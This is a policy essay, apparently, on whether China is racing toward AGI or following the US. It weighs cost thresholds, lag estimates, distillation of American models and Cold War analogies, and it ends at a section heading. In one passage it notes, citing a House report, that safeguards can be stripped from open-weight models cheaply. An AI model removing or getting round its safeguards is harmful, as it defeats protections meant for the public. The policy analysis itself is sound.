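The United States could ease its export controls to test whether China is secretly racing to AGI or doubts that AGI is near or decisive and is building only because of the controls. A doubter should slow down, whereas a racer would take whatever chips it could get. Beijing's early limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip pointed towards doubt. But the test is risky, because a racer would have the chips by the time the answer was clear.

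## Following close behind as a reasonable answer to doubt

A government that doubts AGI can still act as a fast follower, letting others pay for the first breakthrough and copying it soon after. For Beijing, that would be sensible if leading is expensive and a few months' delay does little harm, but disastrous if a short lead turned out to be decisive.

### What it costs to lead

Suppose that leading costs a country 100 more than following, and that a follower gets AGI six months after the leader. The follower loses 1,000 from the delay if AGI is decisive, but only 20 in sales and influence if it isn't. A country that puts the chance of decisiveness at 5 per cent expects to lose 69 by following, so it should let its rival lead. At 10 per cent it expects to lose 118, so it should spend the extra 100 to lead. The two strategies are equally good at about 8 per cent.

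That threshold moves with the length of the delay and the cost of leading. If both losses grow in proportion to the delay, leading pays only when the chance of decisiveness is above these figures:

| Extra cost of leading | Three months late | Six months late | Twelve months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| 200 | 39% | 18% | 8% |

Halving the delay raises the threshold as much as doubling the cost of leading does. Real losses may not grow so smoothly with delay, because a leader needs time to turn a better model into weapons or wealth. If a follower three months behind would lose only 100 even in the worst case, leading at a cost of 100 would never be worthwhile.

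Following close behind can also mean losing sales. At AGI-Next, a Beijing summit held in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that a very good model might do eight or nine of a worker's ten daily tasks and a weaker one five or six (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The worker doesn't know which tasks the weaker model will fail, so has to keep checking it, and many Americans will pay a premium to avoid that. If being six months late cost 100 in sales alone, leading would be worthwhile even for someone certain that AGI would never be decisive.

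### How a follower catches up

The easiest thing for a follower to gain is the knowledge that something can be done, which Soviet physicists also had after Hiroshima. Yao said that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese laboratories expect to work it out within months, helped by whatever the leader has published. They find it much harder to work on something like long-term memory, when nobody knows whether it will succeed. A follower also avoids paying for the leader's failures. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the summit that rich laboratories seem to waste chips on training things that turn out to be useless.

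Open-weight models are another source. Their developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so anyone can download, study and build on them. Meta's Llama models were once the standard choice, but Brookings reports that Qwen has overtaken them in popularity. Chinese laboratories can now learn from one another, so one company's success in catching up helps the rest.

Distillation lets a laboratory learn from a stronger model even when its developer keeps it closed. The model's answers give the laboratory worked examples of good code or reasoning that it would otherwise have to produce itself. Laboratories also gain knowledge through hiring, and Tencent gained some of OpenAI's knowledge when it hired Yao. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer also list smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments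 among the ways Chinese laboratories draw on American work.

Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories also expect to reuse the leader's safety work. This is an advantage for a follower, because the leader meets each new danger first. But the follower needs the leader to publish its solutions, and a method developed for one model may not work on another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also says that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

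### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 depend heavily on who runs the tests. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 model about two months behind American ones. CAISI, the US federal centre that tests advanced models, put it about eight months behind, using some unpublished tests that developers can't prepare for. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to follow, because with a leading cost of 100, a two-month lag puts the threshold at 29 per cent and an eight-month lag puts it below 6 per cent. A government that trusted its laboratories' own scores could be too content to stay behind.

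The three best open-weight models in April 2026 were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, divided opinion. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index and trailed only two newer American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, then tried it on hacking tasks. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found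 that it performed well below the newest American models. That fits an earlier British estimate, reported by The Decoder, that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret than gaps in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, a record low. Two months later, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, or 28 per cent, compared with four points in January.

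Part of that change comes from the new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long, complex tasks, at which Chinese models are weaker. But American models also pulled away. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

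Most of the independent estimates put the lag at four to nine months, but each month now brings more progress than it used to. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had been almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At that rate, a follower seven months behind lacks about as much capability as one 13 months behind would have lacked before April 2024. Thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

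The lag may matter most in hacking. The House committees report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos had been five months earlier. They conclude that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in this field. But five months is close to six, and a better reason for worry is that anyone could download Zhipu's model, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

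### The odds of overtaking

At AGI-Next, the moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was "quite high", provided China could make advanced chips and its companies could win business customers. Lin called it a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When pressed for a number, he said 20 per cent and called even that very optimistic.

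Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, gave no figure. He saw hope in younger researchers willing to take risks, but he had warned in his speech that the gap with America might still be widening. American companies keep most of their models closed, he said, and Chinese successes in open models can create a false impression of parity.

Lin's estimate changes the price comparison, in which a country that paid to lead was certain to come first. If the extra 100 buys only a 20 per cent chance of coming first, and a country that tries and fails is as late as any follower, then trying to lead is worth the money only if the chance of decisiveness is above 49 per cent. Lin was talking about companies, and a state that pooled its chips might do better. But a Chinese official who shared his pessimism could think it quite likely that AGI would be decisive and still see little point in trying to get there first.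 Such an official would have better reasons to seek a treaty, or to prepare to sabotage the leader.

### The distillation dispute

Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have complained of similar campaigns. The House committees accept the charge and also conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. But they also found that American firms were helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on.

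Chinese documents show that training on American models' output is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that the methods are increasingly sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This evidence is independent of American competitors' claims, but it doesn't show how much of Chinese developers' progress the practice explains.

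Chinese state media accuse Washington of hypocrisy. China Daily's August editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) pointed out that a new American safety framework exempted Chinese open-weight models from government testing, which left American companies free to use and distil them. It argued that American politicians find it easier to cast China as a villain than to face a strong competitor. American companies do build on Chinese models, as the House committees complain, but this isn't equivalent to copying Claude, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models for others to use, while Anthropic says the accounts that copied Claude were fraudulent.

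Some Americans also doubt that distillation explains China's success. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, said that Kimi K3 was too good for its performance to be "explained away by distillation or anything like that". His view carries some weight because, as the newsletter Interconnects points out, many people in this debate have an incentive to play down the best open models. Brookings also considers distillation only part of the explanation, because Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. If so, distillation can make a follower look closer to the leader on familiar tests than it is on the tasks that worry governments.

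### Does it matter who invents AGI first?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known historical case that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it. On this view, a country that gets AGI six months after its rival could still overtake it by putting AGI to work across its economy.

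The argument seems to favour China. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, notes that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States. He asks what could happen in six months that would put the winner in a categorically different position. But Ding himself argues that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. The figures on AI use in the two countries don't settle the matter.

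Followers can also spread their models abroad. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who want "low-cost technology exports" to create lasting dependence. That would give the country in second place some influence. But low prices are part of the models' appeal, and Huxiu reports that their price advantage has nearly gone. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 15 points higher.

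Those who think AGI will be decisive have a strong reply to Ding. Electricity and machine tools took decades to spread because people had to rebuild factories and learn new skills, which gave latecomers time. AI that can do most cognitive work could do much of the redesigning itself. Chow describes a common belief that whoever first achieves recursive self-improvement will leave competitors far behind. Military uses also don't require AI to spread through the economy, since a state needs only a few laboratories and factories to build a weapon. Ding's three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and none involved a technology that could improve itself.

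His argument is more convincing if robots, power stations and human institutions hold AGI back, as they did earlier technologies. Someone who expects this can reasonably accept a six-month delay. But he can't show from this argument that AGI will be like electricity, which is what believers and doubters disagree about.

### When following stops working

A follower can't distil a model that it can't use. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* estimates the gap at under two months if one compares public releases, but about six if one counts Mythos, which Anthropic already had in February 2026. If American companies kept their best models for their own research, Chinese laboratories would lose a source of training data and a reliable measure of their lag, which could double before Beijing noticed.

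Self-improvement could lengthen the follower's lag further, especially if the leader has more chips to run its AI researchers on. Suppose the leader builds three new generations of models in six, four and two months. A follower that starts six months later and takes 50 per cent longer on each generation will finish the third one 12 months behind. When the leader completes its third generation, the follower will still be working on its first. Huxiu suggests that something like this has begun, noting that the share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

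Computing power is the other weak point, because knowing how to build a model is little use to a laboratory that can't train it. Lin thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's share, while American laboratories put a huge amount into next-generation research. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

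These problems may well arrive together. A leader whose models have become very good at research has more reason to hide them, and its advantage in chips matters more. Following is therefore safest while AI is an ordinary product and riskiest when being late would mean a loss of 1,000. A government that judged the strategy by its record since 2023 could underestimate this risk, because following has been easier in those years.

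### Choosing to follow and having to follow

Froman writes that China concentrates on industrial uses "by choice or by necessity", and Brookings thinks that both play a part. It is hard to tell from outside which is at work. One government might put the chance that AGI will be decisive at 5 per cent and be able to lead at an extra cost of 100. Another might put the chance at 15 per cent but face an extra cost of 200 because chips are scarce. If following would leave each of them six months behind, both should follow. If chips became plentiful and the second government's cost fell to 100, it would start to race, while the first would continue to follow.

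How a laboratory uses spare computing power may be a better clue to whether it wants to lead than its ranking is. A company that is happy to follow would use extra chips to serve more customers, while one that would rather lead would use them for the kind of research Lin says his team doesn't have the chips for. Even this could mislead, because more chips wouldn't quickly change a third reason for following, which has little to do with policy or chips. Yao said Chinese researchers still prefer safe problems to risky ones.

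### If the leader slows down

Americans who oppose a slowdown often assume that China would keep going at the same speed and take the lead. Tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and that this depends on how much of China's progress is its own.

Suppose China is seven months behind and normally keeps pace, and the United States pauses for six months. If China could continue at full speed, its lag would shrink to one month. If half its progress depended on American work that was no longer available, it would advance only three months and still be four behind. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress actually depends on American work. If Ball and Brookings are right that distillation explains only part of that progress, China would slow down less than the House committees' account implies.

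A pause also wouldn't end that help immediately. A follower seven months behind could keep learning from models the leader had already released, and would slow down most as it caught up and ran out of things to copy. It would then have to find the next method itself, which Yao thinks is what Chinese laboratories do worst. A pause would slow the follower sooner if American companies also blocked distillation, and tilmanr and Schaeffer prioritize blocking it because distillation seems both influential and possible to stop.

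## The atomic bomb and the Moon: rivals who joined late

Governments have doubted a rival's technology before. During the Second World War, officials in Germany and the Soviet Union knew an atomic bomb might be possible, but neither country made a serious effort to build one. The Soviet Union began a crash programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb four years later. In the 1960s it joined the race to the Moon three years after the United States and never landed anyone there.

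### Germany's judgement in 1942

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner. The German army's weapons office soon set up a project to research it. According to the historian Mark Walker, a few dozen scientists made modest progress for two years while Germany seemed to be winning the war without new weapons. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, the office decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian council.

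German officials had heard how powerful a bomb could be, but they doubted that anyone could build one in time. In early 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would be explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". The officials also thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed, according to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). They were nearly right about the timing, since Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. If the war in Europe had lasted until the autumn, their judgement might have been disastrous.

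Some German physicists grew more worried about an American bomb, as Plokhy describes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Heisenberg cited that possibility to argue for continuing Germany's research. But when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious. The Stanford historian David Holloway tells this story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, recorded in 2018.

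After the war, Heisenberg blamed Germany's leaders, saying they had forbidden any major project that did not promise quick returns, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*. That is hard to reconcile with the two billion marks Germany spent on the V-2 rocket from mid-1942, compared with about ten million on the uranium project.

Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker thinks they did as much as they could with the resources they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, reply that nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had done so in a few days in 1940. Popp and his co-authors think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started by about mid-1940, but it had just defeated France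 and saw no need for them. If they are right, German officials judged how near the bomb was without a proper study of what building one would take.

The German scientists' own doubts lasted until August 1945, when the British were holding ten of them in a country house and secretly recording them. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) quotes Heisenberg's response to the news of Hiroshima, which was to suggest that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. He accepted the news only after a fuller radio bulletin three hours later.

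### Why the Allies kept racing

American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving the project a lower priority. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and would reach the same conclusions. The German scientists understood many of the same possibilities but judged a bomb harder and riskier to build.

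Compton's colleagues had real but ambiguous evidence. Many believed that Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, partly because its scientists had split the atom first. Germany was also collecting heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was to start a chain reaction in uranium. The Germans did want it for that purpose, but the chain reaction was for an experimental reactor, and they had no bomb programme.

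Signs of German doubt were also available. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied these journals in Britain and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a German paper that suggested the Germans did not understand a crucial point, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Popp and colleagues doubt that the Americans ever studied the German literature systematically.

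By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. His caution was understandable, given what a German bomb could have done, but it set a standard that almost no intelligence could meet, because nobody could prove from outside Germany that no hidden project existed.

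Groves sent a team of soldiers and scientists, code-named Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had put several leading scientists on the university's staff. The scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers, HistoryNet reports. The papers, along with interviews, laboratory inspections and tests of river water, convinced him that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one in a reasonable time. Groves apparently wanted more proof, and got it only when the Allies seized Germany's remaining materials and scientists in spring 1945.

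The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and its first large plutonium reactor had started up in September, two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg. Popp and colleagues argue that by then the project had too much momentum for anyone to consider stopping it. It also had a new target, because the United States was still fighting Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos. He later said that his whole reason for being there had gone.

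Germany's doubts about the bomb did not slow the Americans, because the Americans were not certain of those doubts until after they had built the factories. By then they wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had much better information about its rival. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet authorities did nothing with it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and a weapon that might take years to build could not stop them. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the information was too good and might be a trap.

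Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who soon took charge of it, could see from intelligence how far behind it was. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria that foreign countries had concentrated scientists and engineers on the problem on an unprecedented scale. He called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". Even so, in May 1945 he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for his laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed around 1,000 people at most.

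Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945. They gave the wrong day and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, about a quarter of the real figure. Holloway has seen no evidence that Stalin knew the Americans planned to use the bomb on Japan, and thinks Hiroshima shocked him. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority.

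Stalin had known for years that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he changed his mind once he knew that it worked, that it could destroy a city, and that the United States was willing to use it. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods (Kurchatov, 1946, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

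Kurchatov's team also had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. They decided to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for having a copy ready to test. The test took place on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, *Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, 2019). The team was 20 months behind its own schedule, but its speed amazed the Americans. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

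The Soviet crash programme took four years, even with the design in hand. The Americans had needed three from the formal start of the Manhattan Project to their first test. Soviet engineers had to close their first plutonium reactor for a year, and their enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. At first they didn't know where to get enough ordinary uranium. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved them about a year. About half of the programme's 600,000 people were mining or prospecting.

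Groves had tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, much as Washington now restricts advanced chips. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The shortage delayed the Soviet project, but once uranium became a priority, prospectors found plenty of it, especially in eastern Germany. Chips may be harder to replace, because a country has to build the factories that make them. But Groves's estimate of the world's supply was too low because nobody had had much reason to search, and a forecast of China's chip production could also prove too low if Beijing suddenly cared much more about AGI.

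The United States did not gain a decisive strategic advantage during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb as a threat, but not to attack. He tried to deny them any benefit by refusing to look intimidated, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But the United States had few bombs in those years, and its people were tired of war. A monopoly on superintelligence might be far more useful, so this case weakens the argument for a dash without refuting it.

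Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, hoping that a common danger would bring them together. Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him. He thinks greater openness might still have reduced mistrust. Telling a skeptical government about a powerful technology can also persuade it to compete.

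### The Moon

The United States was behind the Soviet Union in space when it began the Moon race. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and on 12 April 1961 it sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit. President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers for a contest that the United States could win. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun recommended a landing on the Moon, because it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, and both countries would have to build one from scratch. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

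Kennedy cared mainly about the competition. In November 1962 he told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the expense made sense only if the United States beat the Russians. He assumed that the Russians also wanted to reach the Moon first.

For three years the Soviet leadership let Kennedy's Moon challenge go largely unanswered while its rocket designers argued over what to build, as the historian Asif Siddiqi describes in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000). Soviet space successes had come from adapting military missiles, and the armed forces had little use for a Moon rocket. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said publicly that his country had no plans at present to send cosmonauts to the Moon, and wished the Americans success.

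Some Americans argued that there was therefore no race and that NASA should spend less. Kennedy replied that he would not bet on Soviet intentions. Khrushchev seems to have been telling the truth, but only nine months later, on 3 August 1964, the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a Moon landing by 1967 or 1968. No single event like Hiroshima explains the change, but the Americans were by then flying large rockets and plainly meant to keep Kennedy's promise, and Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet designer, had been lobbying for a Soviet landing.

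The decree also divided the work, giving Korolev's bureau the landing and his rival Vladimir Chelomei a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon with a different rocket and spacecraft. Korolev had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's foremost engine designer, over which fuel to use. He turned instead to a maker of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were small, so the first stage of his N1 rocket needed 30 of them. Korolev had designed the N1 to lift about 75 tonnes, and his team now had to raise that to about 95. Korolev died in January 1966.

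Unlike the Americans, the Soviets never fired their rocket's complete first stage on the ground, because they wanted to save time and money. The rocket, the N1, first flew in February 1969 and failed. In July, 17 days before the American landing, a second N1 fell back and destroyed its launch pad. Two more failed in 1971 and 1972, and the Soviets gave up in 1974. They did better at the easier task of flying around the Moon without landing. In September 1968 a Soviet craft carried tortoises around the Moon and back, three months before Apollo 8 took three astronauts into lunar orbit.

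The late start alone probably was not enough to lose the Soviets the race. Their decree came a little over three years after Kennedy's speech. If the N1 programme had begun that much earlier and run into the same problems, its fourth failure would have come in about September 1969, two months after the Americans landed. An earlier start might have left time for proper testing, so the problems might have been different, but the programme would still have had a divided organisation and too little money.

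The Moon race gives some support to Dean Ball's worry that a state that starts late will take more risks. The Soviets skipped the ground test. They also launched the first crewed Soyuz in April 1967 despite many known faults, and its pilot, Vladimir Komarov, died. But NASA was not careful enough either, even though it was ahead. Three months before Komarov's death, three American astronauts died when fire swept through their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal.

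### What it took to change the doubters' minds

| | German bomb | Soviet bomb | Soviet Moon landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader believed | A bomb could decide the war | A bomb would help to shape the peace | A landing would restore American prestige |
| What the doubter believed | No bomb would come in time | Other needs came first during the war | A landing was not a priority |
| What the leader thought of the doubter | It was racing and might be ahead | It was many years behind | It was probably racing |
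| What the doubter thought of the leader | It would not succeed in time | It was building a bomb | It wanted to land by 1970 |
| What changed the doubter's mind | Nothing before defeat | Hiroshima | Visible American progress |
| Time taken to catch up | Never tried | Four years | Never caught up |

In both Soviet cases, the leaders knew of the American programme long before they responded to it. If AI follows the same pattern, Beijing could know accurately what American laboratories are attempting and still not act until it sees the result. Better spying would then do little to change Beijing's mind sooner, though it would help China catch up afterwards, as Fuchs helped the Soviet Union.

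The cases also suggest that a rival's doubt is hard to exploit. The Americans didn't recognise Germany's doubt until it no longer mattered, and Khrushchev's public statement was out of date within a year. These are only three examples, and historians remember them because the races became famous. Governments must also have ignored many rival projects that came to nothing, and historians had no reason to write about their doubt.

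### Where AI is different

The US government ran both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Private companies such as DuPont built much of the equipment, but they worked on its orders and would have stopped if it had stopped paying. American AI companies have their own investors and rivals, so if an intelligence mission like Alsos found that China had no interest in AGI, the White House could not end the American race just by cancelling a programme.

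AI also earns money at every stage of its development, unlike an unfinished atomic bomb or Moon rocket. A government that doubts AGI therefore still wants data centres, engineers and good models for ordinary business, while one that doubted the bomb or a Moon landing had little reason to spend much on it. If Beijing came to believe that AGI was near and decisive, it would start with some of the world's best AI laboratories, whereas Stalin had about a thousand people and hardly any uranium for his bomb project. China might therefore catch up faster than the Soviet Union did, unless the leading country's AI was already improving itself.

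Commercial use also hides intentions, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run a shopping app. By contrast, anyone who knew what the American plutonium works produced would have known it was not an ordinary business.

The greatest difference is that AI has no obvious equivalent of Hiroshima or a landing on the Moon. An explosion shows that a bomb works, and even Heisenberg changed his mind within three hours. AGI has no agreed test, so people could reasonably dispute Brockman's and Huang's claims that it had arrived. Mythos alarmed Washington without settling whether it was AGI or whether the lead would last. A model that caused a disaster or disabled a country's defences might persuade everyone that AI was powerful, but governments could still argue about both questions.

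The lack of a test also makes it harder to know when a race is over. After the Americans reached the Moon, the Soviet Union could turn to space stations and claim, as it did until 1989, that it had never been racing. A government that fell behind in AI would have no such clear moment to stop, and the government in front would not know when it could safely slow down.

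## Missile defence and biological weapons: bargaining between rivals who disagreed

Rivals who value a weapon differently can negotiate over it instead of racing. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with missile defence, which Moscow favoured in the 1960s and Washington in the 1980s, and with biological weapons, which Washington gave up in 1969 and Moscow secretly kept.

### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

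In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought such systems futile because an enemy could overwhelm them with extra warheads, which would cost less than the defences. Soviet leaders found this reasoning repellent. In London in February 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He said that if every country perfected its defences, people could live in peace.

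Kosygin was less committed to ABMs than this suggests. In the same conversation he accepted that one side's defences encourage the other to build more offensive weapons. He also said that ABMs were very costly and that he did not want them.

That June, President Lyndon Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and kept asking when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and that Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. He seems to have thought that the Americans wanted to limit only defences, although Johnson and McNamara told him repeatedly that they meant both, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. In August a Soviet contact hinted at a long argument inside his government, according to a document from the National Security Archive (1967). The contact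 thought McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin privately instead of at a crowded lunch.

American scientists had already been making that case to Soviet colleagues for three years, often through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons. They argued that defences would speed up the arms race. They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous, because a defence works best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, so each side would gain by striking first. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* describes the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation as deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government.

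Rani considers two explanations for the change about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have accepted that defences were dangerous, or their advisers may have told them that defences would not work, so that they gave up almost nothing by agreeing to a limit. A CIA memorandum of August 1970 gives some support to the second explanation. It reported that Moscow had scaled back its own system, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could defeat the system.

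American officials were slow to notice the Soviet interest in limiting missile defence. In January 1970 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited defence against third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin that they would insist on it. That April the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) suggests that the White House may have expected a Soviet refusal, which would have helped it persuade Congress to fund a larger American system. The Soviet delegation instead showed interest, and American officials then worried that the news would leak and turn Congress further against the American system.

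The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. By 1972 little of the 1967 disagreement remained. Soviet leaders had lost much of their faith in defences, and Nixon could not get the votes to build the system he wanted.

### Reagan's shield

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, explored lasers and other weapons in space. The Americans now supported missile defence and the Soviets opposed it. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) describes this as a complete reversal of positions in twenty years.

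*Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) explains that Soviet leaders imagined an American first strike that destroyed most of their missiles, followed by a defence that stopped the rest. They could therefore fear SDI without believing it would be a perfect shield. A weak defence also matters more as arsenals shrink. A defence that can stop 200 warheads hardly matters against 6,000, but if a treaty left the Soviet Union with 500 and a first strike destroyed 300 of them, the same defence could stop all the others. So Moscow had a reason to demand limits on SDI before it cut its missiles, even if it thought SDI would work badly.

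A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, according to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, which draws on the papers of a Soviet defence official. Yet in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two huge programmes for missile defence and space weapons. Podvig traces them to the defence industry, which saw the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a chance to get money for its projects, many of which dated from the 1970s. An American analyst who counted these projects could easily have concluded that Moscow thought SDI would work.

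### One word at Reykjavik

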